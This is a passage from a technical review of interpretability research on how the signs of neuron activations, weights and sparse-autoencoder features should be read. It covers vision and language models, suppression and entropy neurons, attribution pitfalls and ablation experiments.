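With a larger patch of 64 pixels, the least activating patches pushed both averages below zero. The third model, a vision transformer, showed a smaller drop. In ResNet-50, the effect was large in the first and last of the four blocks tested and much smaller in the two between.

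Part of the drop may matter less than its size suggests. The score for these two networks is an average over all positions in the image, so a patch that makes the values in its own corner strongly negative lowers the average even if the values elsewhere don't change. In ResNet-50, the score is also measured before the layer's output is combined with that of a parallel path and passed through ReLU, which may remove some of the negative values before they reach the classifier.

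The least activating patches lowered the activation significantly more than random ones in all 512 channels of VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50, and 615 of 768 neurons in the transformer. Hesse and colleagues conclude that most channels encode absences. This is right by their definition, but the definition is easy to meet, since it only requires that some pattern lower the channel's activation. Such networks have so many negative weights that it would be surprising if many channels failed to meet it.

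A further experiment tested whether the inhibition affects predictions. For every validation image that ResNet-50 classified correctly, the researchers found the channel that mattered most and pasted its eight least activating patches around the border. The prediction changed for 84% of the images, compared with 8% with random patches. But a patch showing part of a German shepherd also adds evidence for "German shepherd", which could change the prediction without any inhibition. When the researchers allowed activations only to fall, the figures were 8.2% and 3.5%. This is a fairer estimate of the effect of inhibition, which is real but modest. Hesse and colleagues note that the estimate is probably too low, because they chose the patches to suit only one channel per image.

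The patches suggest a possible purpose for the inhibition, because channels that were important for one class often had their lowest values on parts of similar classes. For example, a channel that mattered for Border collies had low values on parts of Leonbergers, another dog breed. This evidence is weaker than the numbers above because it rests on looking at examples, and the researchers chose three of eight patches by hand to illustrate each channel. They also published the full sets of eight for two of the three illustrated channels, and these sets contain several different concepts.

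This seems to conflict with Hamblin and colleagues, who found that exciting and inhibiting images in late layers were arbitrarily paired. But the two studies used different networks and chose their features differently, and they may also have been looking for different relationships. A classifier could easily mistake a Leonberger for a Border collie, but the two aren't opposites. Someone who sees six Border collies and has to find the "opposite" image would have little reason to pick another dog.

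### A bias that works through absence

Non-target attribution proved useful in a medical example. In ISIC, a public collection of skin photographs, colourful patches often appear next to benign lesions, and models learn to use them as a shortcut. Hesse and colleagues exaggerated the problem by adding a patch to every benign training image and to no malignant one. The usual correction is to add a penalty during training whenever the score for the correct class depends on the patch. Because only benign images had patches, this penalised using patches as evidence for "benign" but not as evidence against "malignant".

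They therefore trained another model with a penalty on both scores. The table gives average accuracy on validation images with three arrangements of patches:

| Training | Patches on benign images | No patches | Patches on malignant images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 99% | 51% | 2% |
| Penalty on the right class | 92% | 77% | 41% |
| Penalty on both classes | 89% | 81% | 59% |

With the usual correction, the model looks nearly fixed if we test it on images without patches, but its remaining bias shows up when patches appear on malignant images. It recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch and only 17% with one. With a penalty on both scores, the 17% rose to 43%.

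Hesse and colleagues conclude that their method removes the bias, since a model that never sees patches in training also achieves 81%. That conclusion seems too strong, because a patch still cuts the recognition of malignant lesions from 88% to 43%. But the comparison shows that the ordinary method missed a dependence with a large effect. The pattern held when only half the training images had the bias. It also held in a vision transformer, although there the second penalty added only four percentage points in the hardest test.

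The drawback is the amount of computation, since the number of maps grows in proportion to the number of classes, and ImageNet has a thousand. The researchers suggest finding each channel's least activating patches first, then computing maps only for the images those patches came from. In ResNet-50, the average negative attribution was 178 on these images and 112 on random images. Because negative attributions appear even on random images, a single one may be noise and doesn't prove that a concept lowers a neuron's activation.

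### Why a label with NOT in it does not prove inhibition

Some methods label neurons with logical formulas, and a label such as "water AND NOT sea" seems to mean that sea inhibits the neuron. The best-known of these methods, from Mu and Andreas (2020), marks the regions of each image where the neuron is strongly active and searches for the formula whose regions overlap most with them.

Such a formula can contain NOT even if nothing inhibits the neuron. Suppose a neuron detects rivers, and the list of available concepts has "water" and "sea" but not "river". Of 100 regions with water, 60 are river and 40 are sea, and the neuron is active on exactly the 60. The overlap score is the area two sets of regions share divided by the area they cover together. It is 0.6 for "water" and 1 for "water AND NOT sea", so the search picks the second. But sea has no effect on this neuron, and adding some to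 a picture of a river would not change its activation.

Hesse and colleagues ran that kind of test with real labels. For channels whose formula contained a NOT, they pasted a patch of the negated concept into the image. The average activation in VGG19 was 2.51, compared with 2.53 for a random patch on the same channels. In ResNet-50 it was 0.15 for both patches. A NOT label means that a neuron and a concept don't coincide in the dataset. Showing inhibition requires adding the concept to an input on which the neuron is already active and seeing the activation fall.

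### When the tool splits one axis into two features

Many researchers now apply these methods to features from a sparse autoencoder instead of to neurons. The autoencoder takes an activation vector x from the model and computes a list of feature values z, from which it tries to rebuild x:

z = ReLU(W x + b₁)

x̂ = D z + b₂

Each column of D is one feature's direction, and the matching entry of z is how much of that feature is present. Training keeps x̂ close to x and most entries of z at zero.

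The ReLU causes the splitting of signed concepts described in the previous section. If the model uses 2d for masculine and −2d for feminine, a feature with direction d would need a value of −2 to represent feminine. A ReLU can't output negative values, so the autoencoder needs another feature with direction −d. You can't tell from the top texts for the two features that the model has a single axis.

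Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, measured this splitting in small networks that solve equations from physics, where the signed quantities are known in advance. For each quantity, they found the feature that followed it best and computed how much of the quantity's variation that feature explained, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then added a second feature, either the one most opposed to the quantity or a random one. They repeated the procedure on networks that had never learned the equation, some untrained and the rest trained on other equations. The last column shows the gain that 95% of those networks stayed below.

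| Signed quantity | One feature | With opposed feature | With random feature | Gain over random | Gain without learning the equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schrödinger equation, real part | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Slow convection, solution | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Burgers equation, solution | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.27 |

The opposed feature helps far more than a random one in all three cases, as expected if the autoencoder has split a signed quantity. But much of the gain also appears in networks that never learned the equation, and for the Burgers equation those networks can show a larger gain than the trained one. So a pair of opposed features is weak evidence that training gave the model opposed parts. These are small physics networks, and the proportions may differ in language models, but the same constraint causes the split in both.

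### Features that can go negative

The obvious fix is to let feature values be negative. Zhu and colleagues do this with AbsTopK, which keeps the k values largest in magnitude, whether positive or negative. If the candidate values are 3, −5, 1 and 0.5 and k is 2, the ordinary rule keeps 3 and 1, while AbsTopK keeps 3 and −5. Across four language models, from Pythia-70M to Qwen3-4B, AbsTopK rebuilt the activations more accurately at most of the settings tested. It was also slightly better for steering a model's behaviour. On the safety benchmark HarmBench, steering raised one Qwen3-4B score from 17.0 to 81.3 with signed features, and to 78.2 and 79.1 with two non-negative designs.

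These results show that signed features are useful, but not that the two ends of a signed feature usually mean opposite things. The paper's main evidence for that is the "man" and "woman" example. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* studied this more systematically, using a different design in which each feature stays off near zero and can be active on either side. The paper tested this design at three places in the middle of two language models, Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. With half as many features as a standard non-negative autoencoder, the design rebuilt the activations about as well and left far fewer features permanently unused.

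Clearly two-sided features were uncommon among the most active ones. Of the top 64 features at each site, 12 were two-sided at the attention output of Pythia-1B, 5 in that model's residual stream, 3 at the attention output of SmolLM3-3B, and 0 or 1 at the other sites. If we instead count every feature in the half-size dictionary that is active often enough on both sides to measure, the two-sided share is 77% at the MLP output of SmolLM3-3B and between 8% and 32% at the attention outputs. So two-sided features are concentrated in attention only among the top features, not across the whole dictionary.

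Even the two-sided features seldom have opposite meanings. One of the 12 in Pythia-1B responds with one sign to the phrase "Parent Revolution" and with the other sign to the names of media that Rupert Murdoch owns. These topics are different but not opposites. In a blind test, judges could rarely name an opposition between a feature's two sides. The same was true of every other design in the comparison, including pairs of non-negative features that point in nearly opposite directions.

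The likely reason is that an autoencoder with a limited number of features can free one up by putting two unrelated topics at opposite ends of a single direction, provided the topics don't occur together. The shared direction loses at least (1 + c)/2 of the combined strength of the two original directions, where c is the cosine of the angle between them. This minimum loss is zero for exact opposites, where c is −1, and half for directions at right angles. Apparently the benefit of freeing a feature often outweighs the loss. Pushing a signed feature up or down did have opposite effects on the model, which was not true of the pairs of non-negative features. But a researcher who has named the positive side of a feature still has to look at the negative side before naming it, as with a gated neuron.

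### Whether later layers use the signal

Every method so far examines what changes a neuron's activation. The networks for |x| and x in the previous section showed that even a perfect record of that activation doesn't determine the sign of the neuron's output weights. Nor does it show whether the output matters, since a neuron can respond to a concept with complete reliability even if no later part of the network uses its output.

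Patil and colleagues give an example in which a feature's close match to a quantity reveals little about what the network uses. In their network for the Fisher–KPP equation, which describes a spreading front, one autoencoder feature tracked the steepness of the front with a correlation of 0.98. They removed the features that best matched the front's steepness and curvature, and measured how badly the network then violated its equation. As a comparison, they removed features that didn't match these quantities but changed the network's output by about the same amount. Removing the matching features produced a violation only about a tenth as large as the comparison did. In the network for the heat equation, it produced a violation about twice as large as the comparison did in the fourth hidden layer, but about a third as large in the fifth.

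## Evidence from a neuron's weights

A neuron's output weights show the direction that the neuron adds to the residual stream or subtracts from it, which a record of its activations does not. Weights are also much faster to study. Gerstner and Schütze compared the weights of every neuron in a model in less than a minute, whereas finding each neuron's strongest activations in 20 million tokens of text took about 25 hours.

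### From output weights to words

Multiplying the unembedding matrix by w_out gives the neuron's vocabulary projection, a list with one number per token. Each number is how much one unit of activation changes that token's logit, provided the final rescaling factor stays the same.

GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so researchers often read only the two ends of the list. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, summarised the shape of the whole list with three statistics. Variance measures how widely the numbers spread. If the numbers z have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the other two are

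skew = mean of ((z − μ)/σ)³

kurtosis = mean of ((z − μ)/σ)⁴

Skew is negative when the extreme values are mostly low ones. Kurtosis is high when a few tokens have extreme values and the rest are nearly equal. A bell curve has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. Here are three invented neurons with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens:

| Change in the logits | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
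| 100 tokens rise by 1 | 0.002 | 22 | 498 | Prediction neuron |
| 100 tokens fall by 1 | 0.002 | −22 | 498 | Suppression neuron |
| Half rise by 1, half fall by 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Partition neuron |

Kurtosis identifies prediction and suppression neurons, and skew distinguishes between them. In GPT-2 medium, one prediction neuron raises the logits of numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years. One suppression neuron lowers the logits of tokens that contain an opening parenthesis, and one partition neuron raises the logits of tokens that begin with a space and lowers those of all other tokens.

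Gurnee and colleagues compared five copies of GPT-2 medium trained from different random starting points. In all five, prediction neurons became more common from about halfway through the network, and suppression neurons abruptly became predominant at the very end. Five Pythia models, which use separate matrices to read tokens in and to score them, showed largely the same pattern, so GPT-2's use of one matrix for both probably doesn't explain it.

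When Gerstner and Schütze applied these names to OLMo-7B with a strict cut-off, under 1% of its 352,256 neurons fit any of them, and 410 counted as suppression neurons.

OLMo's gated neurons can activate negatively, which reverses their effect on the words, so even those 410 are uncertain. Gerstner and Schütze guessed the usual sign of each neuron's activation from whether its two read vectors point the same way, but they warn that this guess isn't very reliable. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) found that nearly half of the components carrying a prediction in gated models have negative activations, so a label based on w_out alone will often contain the wrong words.

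### Suppression neurons are active before the words they suppress

Suppression neurons lower the logits of a set of tokens, such as years. Gurnee and colleagues found that, contrary to what one would expect, these neurons are active far more often when the next token belongs to that set than when it doesn't. They suggest that the neurons respond when such a token is plausible but not certain.

Suppose, for example, that 0.2% of all tokens are years, and that a neuron is active at 0.3% of positions, with a year coming next at 40% of those. The neuron is then active before 60% of years and only 0.18% of other tokens, a ratio of more than 300. Yet usually no year follows when the neuron is active. If the rest of the network gives a year a probability of 70% at those positions, lowering that probability toward 40% improves the average prediction.

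This neuron's response sign is positive for contexts where a year comes next, but its write sign is negative for years. A researcher with only the activation records would see many such contexts and would probably call it a year-predicting neuron.

Gurnee and colleagues also found many prediction and suppression neurons for the same kinds of word. They propose that these neurons work as an ensemble, in which many neurons with partly independent errors add up to a better-calibrated estimate. This agrees with the earlier argument from log loss. But the evidence is a correlation and the existence of near-duplicate neurons. Showing that suppression neurons improve the probabilities requires changing their activations and measuring the loss.

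### Comparing what a neuron reads with what it writes

A second way to use weights is to compare a neuron's read vectors with its write vector. A neuron that writes along the direction it detects strengthens what was already in the residual stream, while a depletion neuron writes in the opposite direction and weakens it. The cosine of the angle between a read vector and the write vector measures their alignment. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

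A gated neuron has two read vectors, so Gerstner and Schütze use two cosines. Only cos(w_in, w_out) has a meaningful sign, since reversing w_in and w_out together flips cos(w_gate, w_out) without changing what the neuron does. With a cut-off of 0.5, this gives six classes:

| | cos(w_gate, w_out) far from 0 | cos(w_gate, w_out) near 0 |
|---|---|---|
| cos(w_in, w_out) above 0.5 | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
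| cos(w_in, w_out) below −0.5 | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| cos(w_in, w_out) near 0 | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

In the conditional classes, the gate reads a different direction. Such a neuron might strengthen "review" only if the stream also indicates that a verb comes next. A proportional-change neuron writes along its gate direction, and the size and sign of its output depend on w_in. An orthogonal-output neuron writes to a direction it doesn't read.

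Gerstner and Schütze sorted the neurons of 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. In Llama-3.2-3B, 25% of neurons write to a direction they read, and in layers 7 to 11 about half do. Chance can't explain this, because random vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions almost never have a cosine as large as 0.5. More than 80% of these neurons do conditional enrichment.

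In all 12 models, the median of cos(w_in, w_out) is positive in the early-middle layers and negative in the last ones. The late shift towards depletion is mild, since relatively few late neurons pass the cut-off. In all of OLMo-7B, about 122,600 neurons fall in the two enrichment classes and about 13,300 in the two depletion classes.

The classes describe geometry, which is only a rough guide to meaning. For example, the read vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, yet each has a cosine of about 0.7 with a concept at (1, 1). A neuron with these vectors checks for one concept in two ways, and its activation is strongly positive only when both checks succeed. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking and found it in several neurons. Double checking makes detection more precise, but it also means a "conditional" neuron may have no separate condition.

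GPT-2's depletion neurons are at the other end of the network. Gurnee and colleagues found that nearly all of its most frequently active neurons have input and output weights in almost opposite directions, and that these neurons are mostly in the first quarter of the network. They couldn't explain this result. Gerstner and Schütze take the difference as a sign that gated models are organised differently internally. They may be right, but the two groups of models also differ in size and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gate. For now, a claim about where depletion happens in GPT-2 can't be assumed to hold for a Llama model, or the other way round.

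### A depletion neuron that sometimes reinforces

Neuron 31.9634 of OLMo-7B (neuron 9634 of layer 31, the last) has a cosine of −0.85 between w_in and w_out, well inside the depletion class. Gerstner and Schütze found that its write vector points away from "again" and its linear input vector points towards it. The gate vector points away from "again" too, so the two read vectors work against each other. The neuron can be active in three ways:

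| State of the stream | w_gate·x | w_in·x | Activation | Effect on "again" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence both for and against "again" | Positive | Positive | Positive | Lowers it |
| Points away from "again" | Positive | Negative | Negative | Raises it |
| "Again" is a plausible next word | Slightly negative | Positive | Slightly negative | Raises it |

The strongest positive activations are often on punctuation followed by "meanwhile" or "instead". Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the neuron keeps the model from predicting the related word "again" there.

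Negative activations of the second kind occur in texts with no obvious connection to "again". The proposed explanation is superposition: unrelated features can by chance push the stream away from "again", and the neuron would cancel that push. This raises the word's logit, but it is still depletion because the neuron removes what it detects.

In the third row, the neuron does the reverse of what its class name suggests. After the word "once", for example, the stream already leans towards "again". The gate's input is slightly below zero, where SiLU is also slightly negative, so two minus signs cancel and the neuron adds to "again". If SiLU were a ReLU, the neuron would output zero here. These activations are weaker than the others, but they occur in exactly the contexts where someone studying "again" would look.

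Gerstner and Schütze picked this neuron partly because its vocabulary projection was unusually clear, and they offer their account as one possible interpretation. They did no ablations. The signs in the table follow from the weights and the recorded activations, but the purposes are guesses.

### Splitting one neuron into several directions

Many neurons' vocabulary projections mix several topics, so neither end of the ranked token list makes sense. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* treats this as a problem of separating signals. Its method, ROTATE, builds on the observation that neurons other researchers had already tied to a single concept have projections with high kurtosis. In Llama-2-7B, the median neuron in this group had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers.

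ROTATE takes a weight vector w and turns it into a new vector v that minimises

−λ log(1 + kurtosis of v's projection) + 1 − cos(w, v)

The first term favours a v that affects few words strongly, the second keeps v close to w, and λ sets the balance between them. ROTATE then masks the words that contributed most to the kurtosis, so that the next search finds a different direction, and repeats this 50 times. The resulting directions are called vocabulary channels.

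The researchers tested the channels on 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it. Removing a channel from the gate vector brought the neuron's activation close to zero on the inputs that best matched the channel, and left it almost unchanged on other inputs. Some drop was expected, because the researchers chose those inputs for their overlap with the direction they then removed. The informative result is that one channel accounts for nearly all of the activation on those inputs.

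In a test of the output side, the model was given w_out as if it were a word and asked to repeat it. Removing a channel from w_out cut the share of that channel's words in the answers by 87% to 90%, while removing a different channel raised that share by 14% to 24%. This shows that the channels hold separable content, but not what the neuron does with that content in ordinary text.

A language model then wrote a description of each channel from its top words and some activating texts, so the descriptions depend on data, although the channels do not. Between 46% and 71% of the descriptions passed a test in which sentences matching the description had to activate the neuron more than other sentences did, compared with 33% to 49% of descriptions based on sparse autoencoder features. The channels were also combined into descriptions of whole neurons, with one for positive and one for negative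 activations. These did best on moderately strong activations, where they beat the strongest competing method, which used activations alone, in 63% to 69% of comparisons.

### Neurons that the projection barely registers

A vocabulary projection assumes that the final rescaling factor stays fixed. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied neurons that work by changing this factor. These final-layer neurons have large output weights but almost flat projections, which suggest that they do nearly nothing. But training penalises large weights, so a useless neuron would be unlikely to keep them.

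The unembedding matrix maps some directions of the residual stream to nearly zero. GPT-2 small has about a dozen such directions in its 768-dimensional residual stream. The neurons in question write almost entirely into these directions. This has little direct effect on any logit, but the final normalisation divides the stream by a number proportional to its length, and these directions count towards that length.

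Suppose the visible part of the stream has length 4, and the best word leads its only rival by 3 logits, which gives it a probability of 95%. If a neuron adds 3 in an ignored direction, the length becomes √(4² + 3²) = 5, and every logit shrinks to four-fifths of its value. The lead falls to 2.4 logits, and the best word's probability falls to 92%. Gurnee and colleagues had named such neurons entropy neurons because they raise the entropy of the output (how evenly the probability is spread over words).

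To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues mean-ablated each neuron and measured the change in loss twice, once normally and once with the rescaling factor held at its original value. The two results differed a lot for six entropy neurons but not significantly for 100 random neurons. For some of the entropy neurons, little of the effect remained once the factor was fixed. They found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

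One of them, neuron 11.2378 in GPT-2 small, acts as a hedge. It slightly increases the loss when the model is right and prevents large losses when the model is confidently wrong. In one text, the model confidently but wrongly predicted that "Mes" would continue as "Mesotherapy", and the neuron limited the resulting loss. In another test, the inputs were 100-token passages followed by an exact repeat, which makes the model very confident. Capping the neuron at its average activation on the original passage reduced the entropy on the repeat by up to 70%, so the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence.

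Whether an entropy neuron raises or lowers entropy depends on what is already in the stream. If the ignored direction holds −3, adding 3 shortens the stream from 5 to 4 and makes the model more confident. Gurnee and colleagues found two neurons in GPT-2 medium that write in nearly opposite directions, one raising entropy and the other lowering it. They also found that increasing the first neuron's activation sometimes lowered entropy, which could happen when its output cancels what the stream already holds in that direction.

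### Common words, rare words and a sign that surprises

Stolfo and colleagues describe a second family, token-frequency neurons, which do change the logits directly. They raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. When a model is uncertain, its predictions tend to be close to the overall token frequencies, so a neuron that moves the output towards those frequencies makes the model less confident.

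Neuron 23.417 in Pythia 410M moves the model's predictions towards the true token frequencies. Its weights would lead most people to expect the reverse, since they lower the probability of common tokens and raise that of rare ones. But the model on average predicts common tokens more often than they occur. If "the" makes up 5% of text and the model gives it 9%, moving towards the true frequency means lowering its probability. The neuron's write sign is correct as measured, but its function depends on the rest of the network overpredicting common tokens, which can't be seen from the neuron's weights.

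Other last-layer neurons have an unusually large effect on rare tokens. In *Emergent Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) mean-ablated neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia models and sorted the most influential into those that boost rare tokens and those that suppress them. According to the main text, the two groups have similar activations, with an average cosine similarity of 0.32 between them, compared with 0.41 within each group and 0.03 among random neurons.

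The evidence for this looks much weaker in the paper's appendix. Across five models, the average correlation between the two groups is 0.01 to 0.04, and in two of the GPT-2 models it is no higher than between two random groups. Unlike the cosine, correlation subtracts each neuron's average first, which may explain part of the gap. We can safely conclude that neurons with opposite effects on rare tokens don't need to have opposite activations, but whether they work together is an open question.

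*Distributed Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025), a follow-up by the same researchers, found that about 1% of last-layer neurons stand out for their influence on rare tokens, but found no such group for common tokens. These neurons don't form a separate cluster within the layer. The paper ranked neurons by the size of their effect and ignored its sign, so the ranking doesn't show how many of these neurons are suppressors.

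### Writes that later components erase

Projecting w_out doesn't show how active the neuron is. Direct logit attribution accounts for this by projecting a component's actual output on a given input. It still assumes that this output stays in the residual stream until the end.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear failure of this assumption in a small model with four layers. They studied attention heads, but a neuron's write can disappear in the same way. To follow an output vector b through the network, they measured how much of it a later vector a contains:

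projection ratio = (a·b) / ‖b‖²

The ratio is 1 if b is fully present in the stream and 0 if it is gone. It is negative for a component that writes against b. For one head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 through the second layer, then fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention heads. Six of those eight heads wrote against the first-layer head's output, and together they removed about 91% of it.

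The six heads' outputs might have opposed the first head's output by chance, so the researchers removed the first head's output from the input those six heads copy. The erasing stopped, and the ratio stayed at 0.91. The six heads therefore read the first head's output and cancel it, probably because the residual stream has limited room and the space can be used for other information.

Direct logit attribution gives a misleading account of both sides. The sentence "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" should end with "bottom", and attribution credits the first-layer head with promoting "bottom" over "top". Janiak and colleagues fed that head unrelated text while leaving the prompt unchanged. Its score for "bottom" hardly changed, so the head wasn't using the sentence to reach the answer. The same happened with prompts ending in "State", "Church" and a double underscore in Python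 code. Four other heads with high scores lost them when given unrelated text, as expected if they were using the prompt.

The erasing heads' scores have the opposite sign to the first head's. Over 30 text samples, the two were strongly anti-correlated (r = −0.70), and the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the first head's apparent contribution. On the cupboard sentence, the erasing heads are removing earlier output that happens to overlap with the word "bottom". A researcher who examined only these heads would see them writing against the right answer and might mistake them for suppressors of "bottom".

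Janiak and colleagues recommend using many prompts with different correct answers, so that constant contributions average out, and also using activation patching. Their demonstration shows that a negative write sign can be accurate and still give the wrong idea of what a component is for, but it covers only one head in one small model and doesn't show how common erasure is in large models.

### What a neuron could do and what it does

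Suppose two neurons have the same write vector, which lowers the logits of years by 5 for each unit of activation. One is active on one token in ten and the other on one in a million. Their vocabulary projections are still identical, because output weights show what a neuron would do if it were active, not when or how often it is active. The read vectors give some information about when, but only in combination with the streams the network actually produces.

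In a newly trained model with the architecture of GPT-2 small, Oskin found that a component's contribution depends about equally on its weights and on when it is active. Reading the write vector alone narrowed the tokens a component promotes to about a seventh of the vocabulary, which is still thousands. Collecting the predictions to which each component contributed most was more informative, and let Oskin name the output of almost half the components. Most of the labels were grammatical, such as "first names" or "units of measurement". Components with a larger credited share of a prediction also did more damage when removed (r = 0.60).

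Input weights are even harder to interpret through the vocabulary. When Oskin used the unembedding matrix to guess the eight tokens that activate a neuron most, the guesses were right 7% of the time, compared with 1.6% by chance. Comparing the input weights with each token's average representation in the neuron's own layer raised this to 59%. The unembedding matrix is suited to representations at the end of the network, so the word lists it gives for input weights in earlier layers need particular caution.

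Oskin's results also show that thousands of components push against whatever word the model predicts, and that most of these pushes are small and cancel out. For a typical prediction in this model, the contributions against the predicted word add up to 20 times the net contribution in its favour. The median over 18 models is seven times. Finding that a neuron pushes against the right answer on some prompt is therefore weak evidence that its function is to suppress that answer.

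Oskin tested whether models have dedicated suppression for rejected words, using 100 pairs of positions for each of six models. The positions in each pair share their last four tokens but end in different confident predictions. Oskin did not find the unusual opposition to the losing word that dedicated suppression should produce. The total push on the losing word was positive in at least 95% of pairs, and the push on the winner was larger. Removing the eight components that lowered the losing word most made it the prediction in 8% to 26% of pairs, but the same would have happened with any other word.

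This result is compatible with suppression neurons, which lower whole classes of words and seem to act when the model is unsure. Oskin tested for opposition aimed at one losing word, in pairs where the predictions were confident. The result also doesn't rule out aimed suppression elsewhere, since one of the six models, GPT-2 small, has the suppressing attention heads mentioned earlier.

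## Evidence from changing one neuron or head at a time

Researchers test whether a model relies on a neuron by changing the neuron's activation and running the model again, because activation records and weights don't show this. The direction in which the output changes gives the sign of the neuron's measured effect, but that sign can be wrong for reasons that have little to do with the neuron.

### Removing only the negative side

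The cleanest test of whether negative values matter is the experiment by Kong and colleagues mentioned earlier, which removed the negative pre-activations of a few neurons and left everything else alone. They chose "Wasserstein neurons", named after a measure of the distance between two distributions. Finding these neurons involves recording each neuron's pre-activations on many tokens, rescaling them to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and measuring how far the values would have to move, on average, to form a bell curve. Neurons with a large distance tend to give very different pre-activations for very similar inputs. For the 1% of neurons in each layer with the largest distance, Kong and colleagues replaced the gate's pre-activation a with max(a, 0).

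Almost any damage to a model will hurt its grammar somewhat, so the experiment needed controls. One control made the same change to a random 1% of neurons. The other made it to the neurons with the smallest Wasserstein distances, adding more neurons until the model's perplexity on ordinary text (e raised to the average log loss) matched that in the main experiment. This took 40% of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, 50% in Mistral 7B and 20% in Qwen3 8B.

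The grammar tests consist of paired sentences, one grammatical and one not. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. BLiMP covers grammar broadly, and TSE covers a few demanding rules such as subject-verb agreement.

| Model | Test | Unchanged | 1% Wasserstein | Matched control | 1% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
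| Llama | BLiMP | 81.2 | 77.5 | 81.5 | 81.1 |
| Llama | TSE | 84.4 | 55.2 | 85.9 | 84.1 |
| Mistral | BLiMP | 83.3 | 77.9 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| Mistral | TSE | 84.6 | 54.6 | 87.2 | 84.5 |
| Qwen | BLiMP | 82.5 | 80.6 | 81.3 | 82.4 |
| Qwen | TSE | 84.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 84.7 |

On TSE, the Wasserstein change brought Llama and Mistral nearly down to guessing, while the matched control did them no harm. On eight tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension, the matched control did more harm. It added about 11 percentage points of errors on average in Llama and 8 in Mistral, compared with about 4 and 1 for the Wasserstein change. Psychologists call this pattern a double dissociation, and it rules out the simplest objection, that grammar tests are fragile and fail first under any damage. Qwen doesn't show the pattern. Its averages on the eight tests were 2.0 points for the Wasserstein change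 and 1.7 for the control, so it shows only a modest extra loss of grammar.

The double dissociation doesn't establish that these neurons compute grammar. The damage was greatest in early layers, whose output many later components may need. In Llama, changing only the first four layers added 20 percentage points of errors on sentences with words like "ever", which need a negative word earlier in the sentence. The experiment also changed 1% of the neurons in every layer at once, so it can't show what any single neuron does. In these models, the change applies only to the gate. A negative gate can give an activation of either sign, depending on the linear input, so the result shows that the models use negative gate values but doesn't show that the neurons oppose anything.

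One neuron in Pythia 1.4B suggests how negative pre-activations could carry grammatical information. Kong and colleagues looked for pairs of tokens that were similar as inputs but that the neuron separated widely, such as the preposition "for" and the determiner "the". In eight of the top ten pairs, both pre-activations were negative. If they were −0.75 and −3, for example, GELU would output about −0.17 and −0.004, and later layers could still use the difference. Clamping would remove it by setting both to zero. The researchers point out that their method therefore affects such pairs more than others, so a correlation between these pairs and grammatical damage may partly come from the method.

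They also reversed the negative outputs of SiLU in Llama instead of removing them, so that −0.27 became +0.27. With 2% of neurons changed, reversing the negative values raised perplexity from 6.5 to 2,277, whereas removing them only about doubled it. They conclude that the sign itself carries information. That is probably right, although reversing a value also changes it by twice as much as setting it to zero. A control that made the outputs more negative by the same amount would separate the two explanations.

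### Does reversing a neuron reverse its effect?

If raising a neuron's activation makes an answer more likely, lowering it should make the answer less likely, at least for small changes. Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024) tested this on factual prompts in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*. They shifted the activations of randomly chosen neurons from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.2 and recorded the probability of the correct answer. They called a neuron linear if the shift and the probability had a correlation of at least 0.95, positive or negative. Between 88% and 97% of neurons were linear in three BERT models and three Llama 2 models, and these split almost evenly by sign. In Llama 2 7B, 46% of the tested neurons were linear and raised the correct answer's probability when shifted up, and another 46% were linear and lowered it.

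So neurons commonly push against the right answer, as Oskin's attributions also suggest. The linearity is not very surprising, because any smooth function looks straight over a short enough range, and one neuron in a large model doesn't move the output far. Zhao and colleagues found that the relationship weakened when they made larger shifts or shifted many neurons together, although the correlation stayed above 0.7 with 4,096 neurons and shifts of up to 0.5. Each slope is also specific to one neuron, one prompt and one answer, so the same neuron can have a different slope on another prompt.

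The effects of larger changes don't always reverse as cleanly. In *Automated Neuron Labelling Enables Generative Steering and Interpretability in Protein Language Models*, Banerjee, Martinez and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label neurons in networks trained on protein sequences. They then generated proteins by repeatedly masking amino acids and having the network fill them in, while replacing each chosen neuron's activation z with Az + B. When A and B were positive, changing neurons with labels such as "high molecular weight" and "low molecular weight" shifted the proteins in the expected directions.

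The researchers expected a negative multiplier to make a "low" neuron act like a "high" one, so they tried A = −10 and B = −5. The effect on the GRAVY score, which measures how strongly a protein repels water, reversed completely. There was no clear effect in either direction on the instability index, which estimates how quickly a protein breaks down. Molecular weight increased whether they used the "high" or the "low" neurons.

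A linear effect could not produce that last result. With these settings, an activation of 1 becomes −15, and a disturbance of that size may make the network favour heavier amino acids whatever the neurons normally do. Applying the same negative multiplier to random neurons would be a good way to check this. The labels are also a problem, because they come from the proteins that activate each neuron most. If a neuron is active on light proteins, we know the sign of its response, but it does not necessarily make proteins lighter. Banerjee and colleagues describe the outcome as highly dependent on the property, so a researcher claiming that a neuron works in both directions has to test both.

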